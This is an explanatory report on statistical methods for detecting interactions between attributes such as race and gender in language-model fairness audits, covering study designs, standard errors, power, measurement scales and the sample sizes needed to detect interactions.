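# Finding interactions between user attributes in language model behavior while controlling false positives

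## What an intersectional audit of a language model measures

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Software built on such models now screens job applicants, recommends credit decisions and sorts patients by urgency (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentFairBench*). A fairness audit checks whether the output depends on who the applicant or patient appears to be. An attribute is a property of the person described to the model, such as gender, that takes one of several values. Most audits examine one attribute at a time, but an intersectional audit examines combinations. For example, it tests whether a model treats Black women in a way that its treatment of Black people and its treatment of women do not predict.

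Some regulators already require figures for combinations of attributes. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). The detailed rules, in the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), call for selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together.

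### Crenshaw's argument

Intersectionality began as an argument about what courts would accept as evidence. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined lawsuits that Black women had brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the US federal ban on employment discrimination. In one of them, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later layoff by seniority. The court would consider a race claim or a sex claim, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although all of them were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join a separate race suit against General Motors. Considered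 separately, neither claim could show a harm specific to Black women.

In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court refused to let Moore represent all women or all Black employees, so she could not use company-wide figures on either sex or race. She could use only figures on Black women, and the court narrowed that pool to those it considered qualified. By the court's count, promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level. Crenshaw observes that so small a sample could not have shown discrimination even if Moore had proved that qualified candidates existed.

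Statistical work on intersectionality tends to quote one sentence of Crenshaw's article, in which she describes the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Crenshaw also writes that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, often as the combined effects of both kinds, and sometimes in a way that is specific to Black women and not a sum of the two. Only the last of these is an interaction in the statistical sense. An audit may therefore find no interaction in a model that penalizes Black women for both their race and their gender. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tests models for interactions, and for this reason calls its definition a working one and does not attribute it to intersectional theory.

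### Cells, main effects and interactions

An invented example will help define the terms. Suppose a model scores résumés from 0 to 100, and the averages below are its true average scores, the ones an auditor would get by submitting an unlimited number of résumés, with equal numbers from each group.

| Average score | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Black | 70 | 60 | 65 |
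| White and Black | 72 | 66 | 69 |

A cell is the set of test cases that share one combination of attribute values, so the table has four cells, including one for Black women. The main effect of an attribute is the change in output linked to it, averaged across the values of the other attributes. For race it is 65 − 73, or −8 points, and for gender it is 66 − 72, or −6 points.

The additive prediction for a cell is the output to expect if the separate effects simply add up. Black applicants score 4 points below the overall average of 69, and women score 3 points below it. The prediction for Black women is thus 69 − 4 − 3 = 62. Their true average is 60. The interaction is the gap between the two, −2 points. In symbols, with ȳ for the overall average and *u* for the distance of each group from it, Rahul and colleagues write the interaction of values *a* and *b* as

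Δ<sub>ab</sub> = ȳ<sub>ab</sub> − (ȳ + u<sub>a</sub> + u<sub>b</sub>).

Another common way to describe the same pattern is to compare the gaps between women and men. Women score 2 points below men among white applicants and 10 points below men among Black applicants, so the gaps differ by 8 points. This is four times the interaction as defined here, because each of the four cells in a two-by-two table differs from its additive prediction by 2 points, and the difference between the gaps combines all four deviations. Readers comparing audits need to check which number each one reports.

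If Black women had averaged 68 in this table, they would still have the lowest score of the four groups, but the interaction would be zero. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a result intersectional.

### Three ways to collect the data

What an auditor may conclude from four such averages depends on how the test cases came about.

A correspondence audit submits cases that are identical except for signals of identity, such as names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the method to labor economics, where researchers sent employers matched résumés and found that those with White-sounding names drew more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied it in 2024 to 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district.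 They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and other details that signal race or gender while keeping the experience and interview answers the same. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then rated every version from 1 to 5. Since the versions of an application share the same qualifications, any systematic difference in their ratings must come from the altered details.

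It is harder to establish what those details convey, because a name that signals race also signals social class and familiarity. Morla and colleagues, who use six names per profile to cross three racial groups with two genders, checked how people perceived the names and found that perceived socioeconomic status tracked perceived race. They conclude that any gap they measure is a response to everything the name signals. The problem is worse for interactions than for main effects. Each name belongs to a single combination of race and gender, so a peculiarity of a few names can look exactly like an interaction, and this risk grows as the number of names shrinks. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty name pairs for each combination, while *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used five.

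A correspondence audit also cannot detect the effect of any cue that it leaves unchanged. Gaebler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hiring system that deletes names and pronouns before it scores applicants. A name-swapping audit would correctly find that names have no effect, but the system could still score people lower for traces of identity elsewhere in the application. Models could infer race and gender from applications that the researchers had stripped in this way.

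A factorial design collects cases for every combination of attribute values. The eight versions of each teaching application form a small one. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used a larger one, in which a model decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied across two genders, six origin groups, three names for each pairing of gender and origin, two university tiers (elite and non-elite) and three university countries, for 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 configurations. Facchini submitted each configuration 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run of a model.

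The design is balanced, with elite universities appearing equally often beside every name, so gender and origin cannot explain the effect of the university. Founders with elite degrees received more money in all 16 model-runs, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and this finding does not depend on how a model interprets a name. The evidence on gender and origin is weaker because each of the twelve gender-by-origin cells has only three names, and Facchini did not check how people perceive those names or how software classifies them.

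When full crossing produces too many combinations, assigning attribute values at random works nearly as well. Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas by independently drawing values for gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion, except that they paired caste only with religions in which it occurs. Both methods create an artificial population in which a rare combination may carry as much weight as a common one, so the results show how a model responds to cues but not how many real people it affects.

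To measure how a system's decisions affect real people, an auditor needs naturally occurring data, meaning records of decisions the system has already made about them, rather than an experiment with invented names. Mufson and colleagues note that New York City's audits generally rely on such records. The largest recent example covers software from the vendor pymetrics that scores applicants on how they play online games and doesn't use a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions and found adverse impact against Black applicants, by the US standard, in 10.62% of the positions that could be tested.

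Explaining it is difficult because attributes are correlated in real populations. Suppose the applicants in the invented table are 90 white men, 10 white women, 10 Black men and 90 Black women. The average is now 73.8 for white applicants and 61 for Black applicants. This gap of 12.8 points is larger than the 8 points in the balanced comparison because part of it comes from gender. A regression, which estimates each attribute's effect while holding the others fixed, can correct for this if the data include the relevant attributes and enough people with the rare combinations, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences. If Black women in some applicant pool were poorer than the other groups, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in an analysis of race and gender alone, as Rahul and colleagues point out. Gaebler and colleagues had the same problem with their Texas teachers.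 Before changing any names, they compared the models' ratings of the real applicants by group, and they could not tell whether the differences came from bias or from the applicants' qualifications.

Audits of real systems nonetheless report compound disadvantages. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the hiring system of a public employment agency in Barcelona and found such a disadvantage for women aged 46–55, with a disparate impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's) of 0.77. Showing that age and gender interact would also require the rates for men of that age and for women of other ages, and some assurance that the groups had similar qualifications.

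### Chance, error and power

The table shows what an auditor would find with an unlimited supply of résumés, which no auditor has. Suppose instead that the auditor submits 25 per cell, and that scores within a cell typically lie about 10 points from the cell's average. Another batch of 25 would give a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of this chance variation. For one cell's average, it is 10 divided by the square root of 25, or 2 points. The estimated interaction combines a quarter of each of the four averages, and its standard error is 1 point.

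Suppose the sample averages match the table, so the estimated interaction is −2, twice its standard error in magnitude. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis of no effect, which here means that race and gender do not interact, though each may have an effect separately. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. It is about 0.046 for this cell. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, auditors reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would flag this cell.

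The choice of null hypothesis matters because rejecting "identity makes no difference at all" would show only that race, gender, or both affect the model's behavior, not whether the two interact.

With a 0.05 threshold, about one test in twenty will produce a false positive where no interaction exists. The opposite error is to miss an interaction that does exist. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there. With a true interaction of 2 points and a standard error of 1, the power is only about 52%, so an auditor would miss the interaction nearly half the time. With 100 résumés per cell, the standard error falls to half a point and the power rises to about 98%, provided that every résumé adds independent information. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power. Facchini used that figure and the 5% threshold to choose 25 repetitions. If an audit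 has low power, a finding of "no significant interaction" is weak evidence that the model treats people evenly.

### How fast the cells multiply

The *DeGraffenreid* court also turned the plaintiffs away because it feared creating new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". This legal argument persuaded few of the court's later critics, but the number of groups does grow quickly. Two attributes with two values each give four cells, three give eight, and *n* give 2<sup>n</sup>, so ten give 1,024. Many attributes have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) works through a modest European list that leaves out age: three two-valued attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds, and twelve nationalities or localities. These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9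 × 12 = 2,592 groups.

An auditor can slow the growth in the number of combinations by crossing only two attributes at a time. The number of pairs rises with the square of the number of attributes, far more slowly than the number of full combinations. Rahul and colleagues have 738 cells with at least 50 personas each. This approach does not test for effects that appear only when three or more attributes combine.

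Dividing 10,000 test cases evenly among 2,592 groups leaves fewer than four per group. With the spread of scores assumed above, the standard error of a group's average would be about 5 points, far more than the 2-point interaction in the table. Himmelreich and colleagues note that when a group contains only one person, a model's accuracy for that group can only be 0 or 1. Real records make the problem worse because they are never spread evenly across groups. In the pymetrics data, race is missing for about 60% of applicants, and only 3.6% report being Black. Even when analyzing race alone, without crossing it with gender, Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. An auditor who writes the test cases can write more, but 25 for each of the 2,592 groups would require 64,800 cases, each with a believable profile.

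More groups also mean more tests. Even if a model had no interactions, testing all 2,592 groups at the 0.05 threshold would flag about 130 of them on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would reduce that to two or three, but it would also cut the chance of detecting a real interaction of twice its standard error from about one half to about one in ten. Restoring that power would require more cases per group, and each attribute added to the audit leaves fewer cases in each group.

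## When a combined effect is an interaction and when it is only a sum

Auditors call a cell intersectional on at least four grounds. Several résumé-scoring audits compare the cell with a control, such as the same résumés without names. Others use the single-attribute criterion, which counts a cell as intersectional if it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Some argue, more loosely, that the result for one cell is statistically significant while the result for another is not. Only the fourth ground, a departure from the additive prediction, is an interaction.

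The four grounds can lead to opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Suppose an auditor tests two models, A and B, with 100 different résumés for each combination of race and gender and another 100 résumés without names. As before, scores within a group typically lie about 10 points from the group's average.

| Average score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 72 | 70 |
| White men | 74 | 71 |
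| White women | 72 | 69 |
| Black men | 70 | 69 |
| Black women | 68 | 71 |

Each average has a standard error of 1 point, and a difference between two averages has one of about 1.4. In model A, Black women score 68, which matches the additive prediction. Black applicants average 69, women average 70, and all named résumés average 71, so the prediction is 69 + 70 − 71 = 68. Black women still stand out when their score is compared directly with other averages. They score below Black applicants as a whole and below women as a whole. They also score 4 points below the résumés without names (p = 0.005), while Black men score only 2 points below them, which is not significant (p = 0.16).

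In model B, no group differs significantly from the control. Black women score 71, while the Black average, the women's average and the additive prediction for Black women are all 70. The 1-point difference from the additive prediction has a standard error of half a point, so the interaction is significant (p = 0.046). An auditor who relied on any of the other comparisons would not have flagged Black women here.

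A comparison with a control measures more than the interaction between two attributes. The 4-point gap in model A includes the effect of race, the effect of gender, any interaction between them, and the effect of having a name at all.

### Why a significant and a non-significant result may not differ

*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), by Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern, warns against comparing significance levels. Gelman's earlier blog post, *the difference* (2005), gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which gives a p-value of 1.2%. Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is far from significant. The two effects differ by 15, but both estimates contribute uncertainty to that difference, so its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.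 The difference is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The problem also arises when p-values fall far on either side of the 0.05 threshold. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, they would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

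Model A has the same pattern. Black women differ significantly from the control and Black men do not, but the 2-point difference between the two groups is not significant (standard error 1.4). Even if it were, it would show only a gender gap among Black applicants. To establish an interaction, the auditor would have to compare that gap with the gender gap among white applicants, which is also 2 points in model A.

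### When addition alone satisfies the single-attribute criterion

More data would eventually settle whether two cells differ, but it would not fix the single-attribute criterion. Rahul and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which a model rates fictional people on anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, the model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If these effects simply add, a Muslim woman gets both increases. On a graph with the two ratings as its axes, the shifts are at right angles, so she lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. That is farther than either shift alone, so the criterion flags her cell even though the attributes don't interact.

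The general result needs some notation. A profile is the list of ratings a person receives, and the shift *u*<sub>a</sub> is the distance and direction from the population's average profile to the average profile of people with the value *a*. Its length is ‖*u*<sub>a</sub>‖. Rahul and colleagues express the criterion as an excess, the amount by which the cell's distance from the population average is greater than the longer of the two shifts:

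excess = ‖ȳ<sub>ab</sub> − ȳ‖ − max(‖*u*<sub>a</sub>‖, ‖*u*<sub>b</sub>‖).

The criterion flags the cell if the excess is positive. Whether addition alone can make it positive depends on the inner product ⟨*u*<sub>a</sub>, *u*<sub>b</sub>⟩, which is the sum of the products of the two shifts' matching entries. It is positive when the shifts point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point against each other. Proposition 3.1 in *LLM GerryMandering* states that if the interaction Δ<sub>ab</sub> is zero, the excess is positive if and only if

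⟨*u*<sub>a</sub>, *u*<sub>b</sub>⟩ > −½ min(‖*u*<sub>a</sub>‖², ‖*u*<sub>b</sub>‖²).

The proof is short. Let *u* be the longer shift and *v* the shorter one (if they are equally long, either will do). Without an interaction, the cell's own shift is *u* + *v*, so the excess is positive exactly when ‖*u* + *v*‖ > ‖*u*‖. Lengths are never negative, so comparing their squares gives the same answer:

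‖*u* + *v*‖² − ‖*u*‖² = ‖*v*‖² + 2⟨*u*, *v*⟩.

The right-hand side is positive exactly when ⟨*u*, *v*⟩ > −½‖*v*‖², and ‖*v*‖² is the smaller of the two squared lengths.

This condition is easy to meet. The inner product equals ‖*u*‖‖*v*‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shifts. For two shifts of equal length, the condition becomes cos θ > −½, so addition alone satisfies the criterion at any angle below 120°. For shifts of 3 and 4 points, the limit is about 112°, and it approaches 90° as one shift becomes small relative to the other.

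When the output is a single score, such as a résumé rating, the angle can only be 0° or 180°, and two penalties always point the same way. Any model that marks down both Black applicants and women, and only adds the two penalties, will therefore satisfy the criterion for Black women. The excess is also positive for white men in model A, because it measures distance in either direction. They score 3 points above average, while white applicants score 2 points above average and men score 1 point above.

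The criterion can also miss a real interaction. Suppose that being Muslim lowers anxiety by 4 points instead of raising depression. The two shifts nearly cancel, so addition puts a Muslim woman 1 point from the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points could put her at most 2.5 points from it, which is still less than the 4 points linked to being Muslim alone. The change in distance also depends on the interaction's direction. In the original example, a 1.5-point interaction along the line of the combined shift increases the Muslim woman's distance from 5 to 6.5 points, but one at a right angle to that line increases it only to about 5.2.

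Rahul and colleagues instead measure how far a cell lies from its additive prediction, which gives the same result whether the cell lies above or below it. On artificial data without interactions, the single-attribute criterion with the usual significance test flagged dozens of cells per dataset.

### How coding changes the reported size

Auditors who do test for departures from the additive prediction may still report different numbers for the same pattern. The earlier invented table had true averages of 74 for white men, 72 for white women, 70 for Black men and 60 for Black women. Two regression equations describe it equally well. If *B* is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones, and *W* is 1 for women and 0 for men, then

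score = 74 − 4*B* − 2*W* − 8*BW*.

If *B* and *W* are −1 instead of 0 for white applicants and men, then

score = 69 − 4*B* − 3*W* − 2*BW*.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows that with 0/1 coding, the coefficient on the product is the difference between the gaps, which here is 60 − 70 − 72 + 74 = −8. With −1/+1 coding, the coefficient is the departure of Black women from their additive prediction, which is a quarter as large.

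The standard error shrinks by the same factor, so both codings give the same p-value for the interaction. But the −2 on *W* in the first equation is the gender gap among white applicants only, whose race is coded as 0. The average gap across both races is −6, so an auditor who reads the coefficient as the model's overall gender effect understates it by a factor of three.

When an attribute has more than two values, the interaction coefficients also depend on the reference category. Suppose women trail men by 2 points among white applicants, by 10 among Black applicants and by 6 among Asian applicants. With white applicants as the reference, the 0/1 coding gives interactions of −8 for Black women and −4 for Asian women. With Asian applicants as the reference, it gives −4 for Black women, +4 for white women and no interaction coefficient for Asian women.

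In 2019, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai proposed a remedy, the average marginal interaction effect, for conjoint experiments, which are surveys where respondents judge profiles with randomly varied attributes. It takes the difference in output between a combination and a baseline combination, then subtracts the separate effects of the two attributes, each averaged over the values of the other attributes. In this report's notation, it is Δ<sub>ab</sub> minus the Δ of the baseline combination. Changing the baseline adds the same constant to every cell, so the differences between cells stay the same. However, a single effect means little on its own. In the two-by-two table, the effect for Black women relative to white men is zero because both groups lie 2 points below their additive predictions.

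*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) estimates such effects by giving every value of every attribute a coefficient and constraining the coefficients, instead of dropping a reference value. The attributes must vary at random. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating a feature of the context that was not randomized as if it were a randomized attribute. In an audit, the job posting might be such a feature.

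Averaging over other attributes also requires weights. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines a main effect as a weighted average of an attribute's effects in each setting of the others. In the invented table, the gender gap is −6 points with equal weights. With weights for a population that is one-tenth Black, the gap is −2.8 points, and the departure for Black women grows from −2 to −3.6. The difference between the racial groups' gender gaps is −8 under both weightings.

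Correlated attributes, which inflated the race gap in an earlier example, can also create a false interaction. Model A has no interaction, but with the same lopsided pool of applicants as in that example (90 white men, 90 Black women and 10 from each of the other two groups), the average scores are 68.2 for Black applicants, 68.4 for women and 71 overall. From these averages, the simple formula predicts 65.6 for Black women. They actually score 68, so the formula gives a false interaction of 2.4 points. Rahul and colleagues avoid this error by predicting scores with a regression that includes all six of their attributes at once.

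Psychologists have disagreed about whether to interpret each cell's residual, its departure from the prediction, on its own. In *Some Things You Learn Aren't So*, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) complain that many researchers ignore the residuals even though the residuals define the interaction. A reply, *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized*, points out that interpreting them separately can lead to nonsense. The invented table supports the reply. Its residuals are −2 for Black women and white men and +2 for the other two groups. Read literally, they mean that the interaction lowers the highest-scoring group's score as much as the lowest-scoring group's. The four residuals of a balanced two-by-two table always have the same size, so they cannot identify the exceptional cell. An auditor should therefore publish the cell averages as well, as VanderWeele and Knol also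 prefer where the data allow it.

### One set of approval rates on three scales

An interaction may also appear on one scale of measurement but not on another. Suppose a model approves loans for 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women.

On the additive scale, the model approves white women 20 percentage points less often than white men, and Black men 20 points less often than white men. If both differences applied in full to Black women, the model would approve 40 − 20 − 20 = 0% of them. It approves 10%, so the interaction is 10 points when measured as the difference between the gaps (the cell's departure is a quarter of that, 2.5 points). The model approves Black women less often than any other group, but more often than the additive prediction.

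On the ratio scale, each attribute halves the approval rate. Halving 40% twice gives 10%, so there is no interaction.

Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the log-odds scale. The odds are the approval rate divided by the refusal rate, or 0.667 for white men and 0.25 for white women and Black men. Each attribute multiplies the odds by 0.375. Applying both gives Black women odds of 0.094, or an approval rate of 8.6%. Their actual rate of 10% is slightly higher, a small interaction of 0.17 in log-odds.

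Even on the ratio scale, the result can depend on whether the auditor compares refusals or approvals. The refusal rates in this example are 60%, 80%, 80% and 90%. Each attribute alone raises refusals by a third, and two such increases would give an impossible 107%. The auditor therefore finds an interaction using ratios of refusals, but none using ratios of approvals for the same decisions.

VanderWeele and Knol report a real case in which the interaction is positive on the additive scale but negative on the multiplicative scale. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but only 0.78 times what multiplying them predicts. If two attributes both affect the outcome, they must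 interact on at least one of these scales, so finding an interaction on *some* scale adds no information once we know that both attributes have an effect.

The purpose of the audit should guide the choice of scale. VanderWeele and Knol favor reporting both additive and ratio measures, and they insist on the additive one because it translates into numbers of people. In the loan example, treating women like men of the same race would bring 20 more approvals per 100 white women but only 10 more per 100 Black women, although the approval rate would double in both groups. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interaction or a similar variation in effects, but only one study reported an additive measure. They attribute this omission to convenience, since logistic regression software produces the ratio measure automatically.

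### Rounding, cut-offs and removable interactions

Scale also matters when the recorded output is coarser than the underlying score. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item that takes whole-number answers. Suppose the underlying score is 2.2 and anything above 2.5 is recorded as 3. If two attributes each add 0.2, either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The underlying effects are additive, but the recorded answer changes only for people with both attributes.

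Rounding artificial answers that contained no interaction made between 660 and 724 of the 738 cells depart from their additive predictions. Most of these departures were far too small to detect. On average, about three cells per dataset departed by enough that the test would probably flag them.

Decisions with a cut-off work the same way. Suppose an employer interviews everyone model A scores at 69 or above. The typical white man (74), white woman (72) and Black man (70) get interviews, but the typical Black woman (68) does not. The interview decisions therefore show an interaction even though the scores do not.

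Geoffrey Loftus described the general problem in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). He imagined a memory experiment in which the probability of a correct answer falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Researchers observe only this probability and rarely know how it relates to the quality of the memory, so they usually can't conclude that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew several curves that could link the two. The interaction in the answers is also present in the memories under some of these curves, disappears under another, and reverses under yet another.

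An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order would eliminate it. The interaction in the invented table is removable. If a score of 60 counted as 68 and the other scores stayed the same, the order would not change, and the four averages would become 74, 72, 70 and 68, which leave no interaction.

A crossover interaction, in which an attribute's effect changes direction, survives any such rescaling. In model B, women score below men among white applicants and above them among Black applicants, and stretching the scale changes neither ordering. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial in which tamoxifen left more patients disease-free after three years in every group except those under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels, who did better without it.

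In a balanced two-by-two table with −1/+1 coding, an attribute's effect reverses only if the interaction coefficient is larger in magnitude than that attribute's own coefficient. The coefficients in the invented table are −4 for race, −3 for gender and −2 for the interaction, so neither attribute's effect reverses. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that the smallest of the three effects in a balanced two-by-two table is always uninterpretable.

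How much this should worry an auditor depends on how the output is used. Loftus was concerned with using a measurement to infer something that isn't directly observed. If a bank acts on a model's approvals, the approval rate is itself the outcome, and an additive interaction in it describes a real difference in how many people get loans. If the auditor takes a rating from 1 to 5 as evidence of an underlying judgment by the model, a removable interaction may reflect only how the scale maps that judgment to numbers.

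### Whether intersectionality requires an interaction

One objection to testing only for interactions is that a person who bears two disadvantages is usually worse off than anyone who bears one, even when the effects merely add. In model A, Black women score 6 points below white men, the largest gap in the table, but a test for interactions would not flag this gap. Crenshaw's account, as noted earlier, includes the combined effects of race and sex discrimination as well as harms that are not a sum.

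The theory that grew from Crenshaw's work further supports the objection. Szendey (2024), in *Accounting for Intersectional Social Identities*, a dissertation on statistical models of intersectionality, draws three ideas from it. Identities are inseparable, since a Black woman is never a woman without also being Black. They are mutually constituted, meaning each shapes and reinforces the others. And their effects depend on the social context. On this view, the additive prediction is already suspect, because it assumes a separate effect of being a woman that is the same for everyone. Szendey also takes the existence of racism and other forms of oppression as a premise. A study that does this uses group differences to describe how oppression works, and a zero interaction would not count against the theory.

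*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) takes the opposite position, also on the basis of legal and social theory. It defines discrimination as multiple when each attribute has its own effect and the effects add, intersectional when the attributes interact but neither has an average effect, and compounded when the attributes have their own effects and also interact. By these definitions, model A shows multiple discrimination, model B shows intersectional discrimination, and the invented table with the −2 interaction shows compounded discrimination.

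They argue that someone who faces multiple discrimination can bring a separate legal complaint about each attribute, whereas someone harmed only by the combination may have no claim. They cite *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*, a case about age and sexual orientation, as an example of a disadvantage that neither attribute would have caused alone. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that claim in 2016 because Parris had not established discrimination on either ground separately. The *DeGraffenreid* court had similarly refused to combine race and sex forty years earlier.

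Kanubala and Valera then tested whether existing fairness metrics can distinguish these forms of discrimination. They simulated loan decisions for 10,000 applicants in each of five scenarios: no bias, bias on one attribute, two biases that add, an interaction alone, and a compound of the last two. They applied four metrics that measure disparities between groups, for example by comparing the lowest approval rate with the highest. All four were higher for the two additive biases than for the interaction alone, and highest for the compound.

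That ranking is weak evidence because it depends on how strong the researchers made each bias, and they drew only one dataset per scenario. The simulated interaction also doesn't fit their definition, which requires the average effects of race and gender to be zero. It affects the decision only for Black women, so it necessarily changes the averages for Black applicants and for women. A pattern meets the definition only if opposite effects cancel exactly, as in model B.

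Another experiment supports their main point better. Every metric rose when they strengthened either the additive biases or the interaction. A high value therefore shows that some group is faring badly, but not whether the cause is a sum or an interaction.

The dispute is partly about terminology, and an auditor can avoid it by reporting two quantities. The first is the gap between a cell and the best-treated group, which shows how badly the cell fares and can be serious even without an interaction. The second is the departure from the additive prediction, which shows whether separate audits of race and gender would have been enough to predict that gap. Rahul and colleagues say that their method does not measure harm, and some of the interactions they found are not obviously harmful. For instance, under their main wording, models attributed more extraversion and less anxiety to queer transgender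 personas than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict.

The departure matters most for deciding what to repair. If a developer offsets the bias in model A by adding 4 points to every Black applicant's score and 2 points to every woman's, all four groups average 74. In the invented table, the average race and gender effects are 8 and 6 points. Adding 8 points for Black applicants and 6 for women gives averages of 74 for white men and Black women but 78 for white women and Black men. Black women still score 4 points below white women, but a developer who checked only the race and gender averages would see no gap.

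## How much data it takes to detect an interaction

Detecting an interaction usually takes several times as many responses as detecting a main effect, because the estimate compares smaller groups and the interaction is often smaller than the effects of the separate attributes.

### Two standard errors

Suppose an auditor collects *N* independent responses from a model, a quarter of them for each combination, or cell, of two races and two genders. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the responses within a cell, meaning their typical distance from the cell's average (10 points in the earlier examples). The average of *n* such responses has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. When the auditor subtracts one independent average from another, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of their squared standard errors.

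The main effect of gender compares the average for *N*/2 women with the average for *N*/2 men, so its standard error is

√(*s*²/(*N*/2) + *s*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*s*/√*N*.

For the interaction, the auditor subtracts the gender gap among white applicants from the gender gap among Black applicants. This difference of differences uses four averages of *N*/4 responses each, so its standard error is

√(4 × *s*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*s*/√*N*.

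With 100 résumés and a standard deviation of 10, these come to 2 points and 4 points. A cell's departure from its additive prediction is a quarter of the difference of differences, and its standard error is also a quarter as large, so testing either quantity gives the same result. Writers on sample size usually report the difference of differences, so the figures below use it too.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of *N*, so halving one takes four times the data. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many responses as detecting the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error must be halved again, which takes sixteen times as many.

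### When the factor of sixteen applies

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the factor this way. He acknowledges that its weakest premise, that interactions are half the size of main effects, is an assumption about the subject matter and not a mathematical result. He has in mind effects that vary moderately between groups, such as 15 in one and 25 in the other, which give an average effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. If the effects are 10 and 30, the interaction equals the main effect and the factor drops to four. If they are 0 and 40, the interaction is twice the main effect and both need the same amount of data.

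In the invented table with the −2 departure, the main effect of gender is 6 points and the difference of differences is 8 points, so detecting the interaction takes only 2.25 times as much data as detecting the main effect.

The factor also depends on what "main effect" means. An auditor who uses 0/1 coding and treats the gender gap among white applicants as the main effect uses only half the data, so the standard error is larger, at 2√2*s*/√*N*. Detecting an interaction as large as that gap takes twice as much data as detecting the gap itself, and detecting one half as large takes eight times as much.

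Some replies appear to contradict Gelman because they measure effect size differently. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the research unit MRC CBU, simulates a two-by-two experiment with 40 measurements and finds about 35% power for each main effect and for the interaction. It gives all three the same coefficient in −1/+1 coding. In that coding, a main effect is twice its coefficient, while the interaction, measured as a difference of differences, is four times its coefficient, so the simulated interaction is twice as large as each main effect. This is Gelman's case of 0 and 40, which in an audit would mean that women fare worse than men among Black applicants and no differently among white ones.

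Using correlations, *Interaction analyses* (Baranger, 2019) finds that an interaction half the size of the main effect needs four times the data, and one a quarter of the size needs sixteen times. On the correlation scale, "a quarter" describes the same pattern that Gelman calls a half. The disagreement is over how large an interaction to expect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types because the expected size depends on their shape.

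An auditor may also start from a gap found in one group. In a 2014 post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Uri Simonsohn considers a researcher who has found an effect and wants to show that another factor weakens it. Suppose 100 men's résumés were enough to detect a racial gap. Showing that the gap differs between men and women then takes 400 résumés if the gap vanishes among women, and 800 if it shrinks by 70%.

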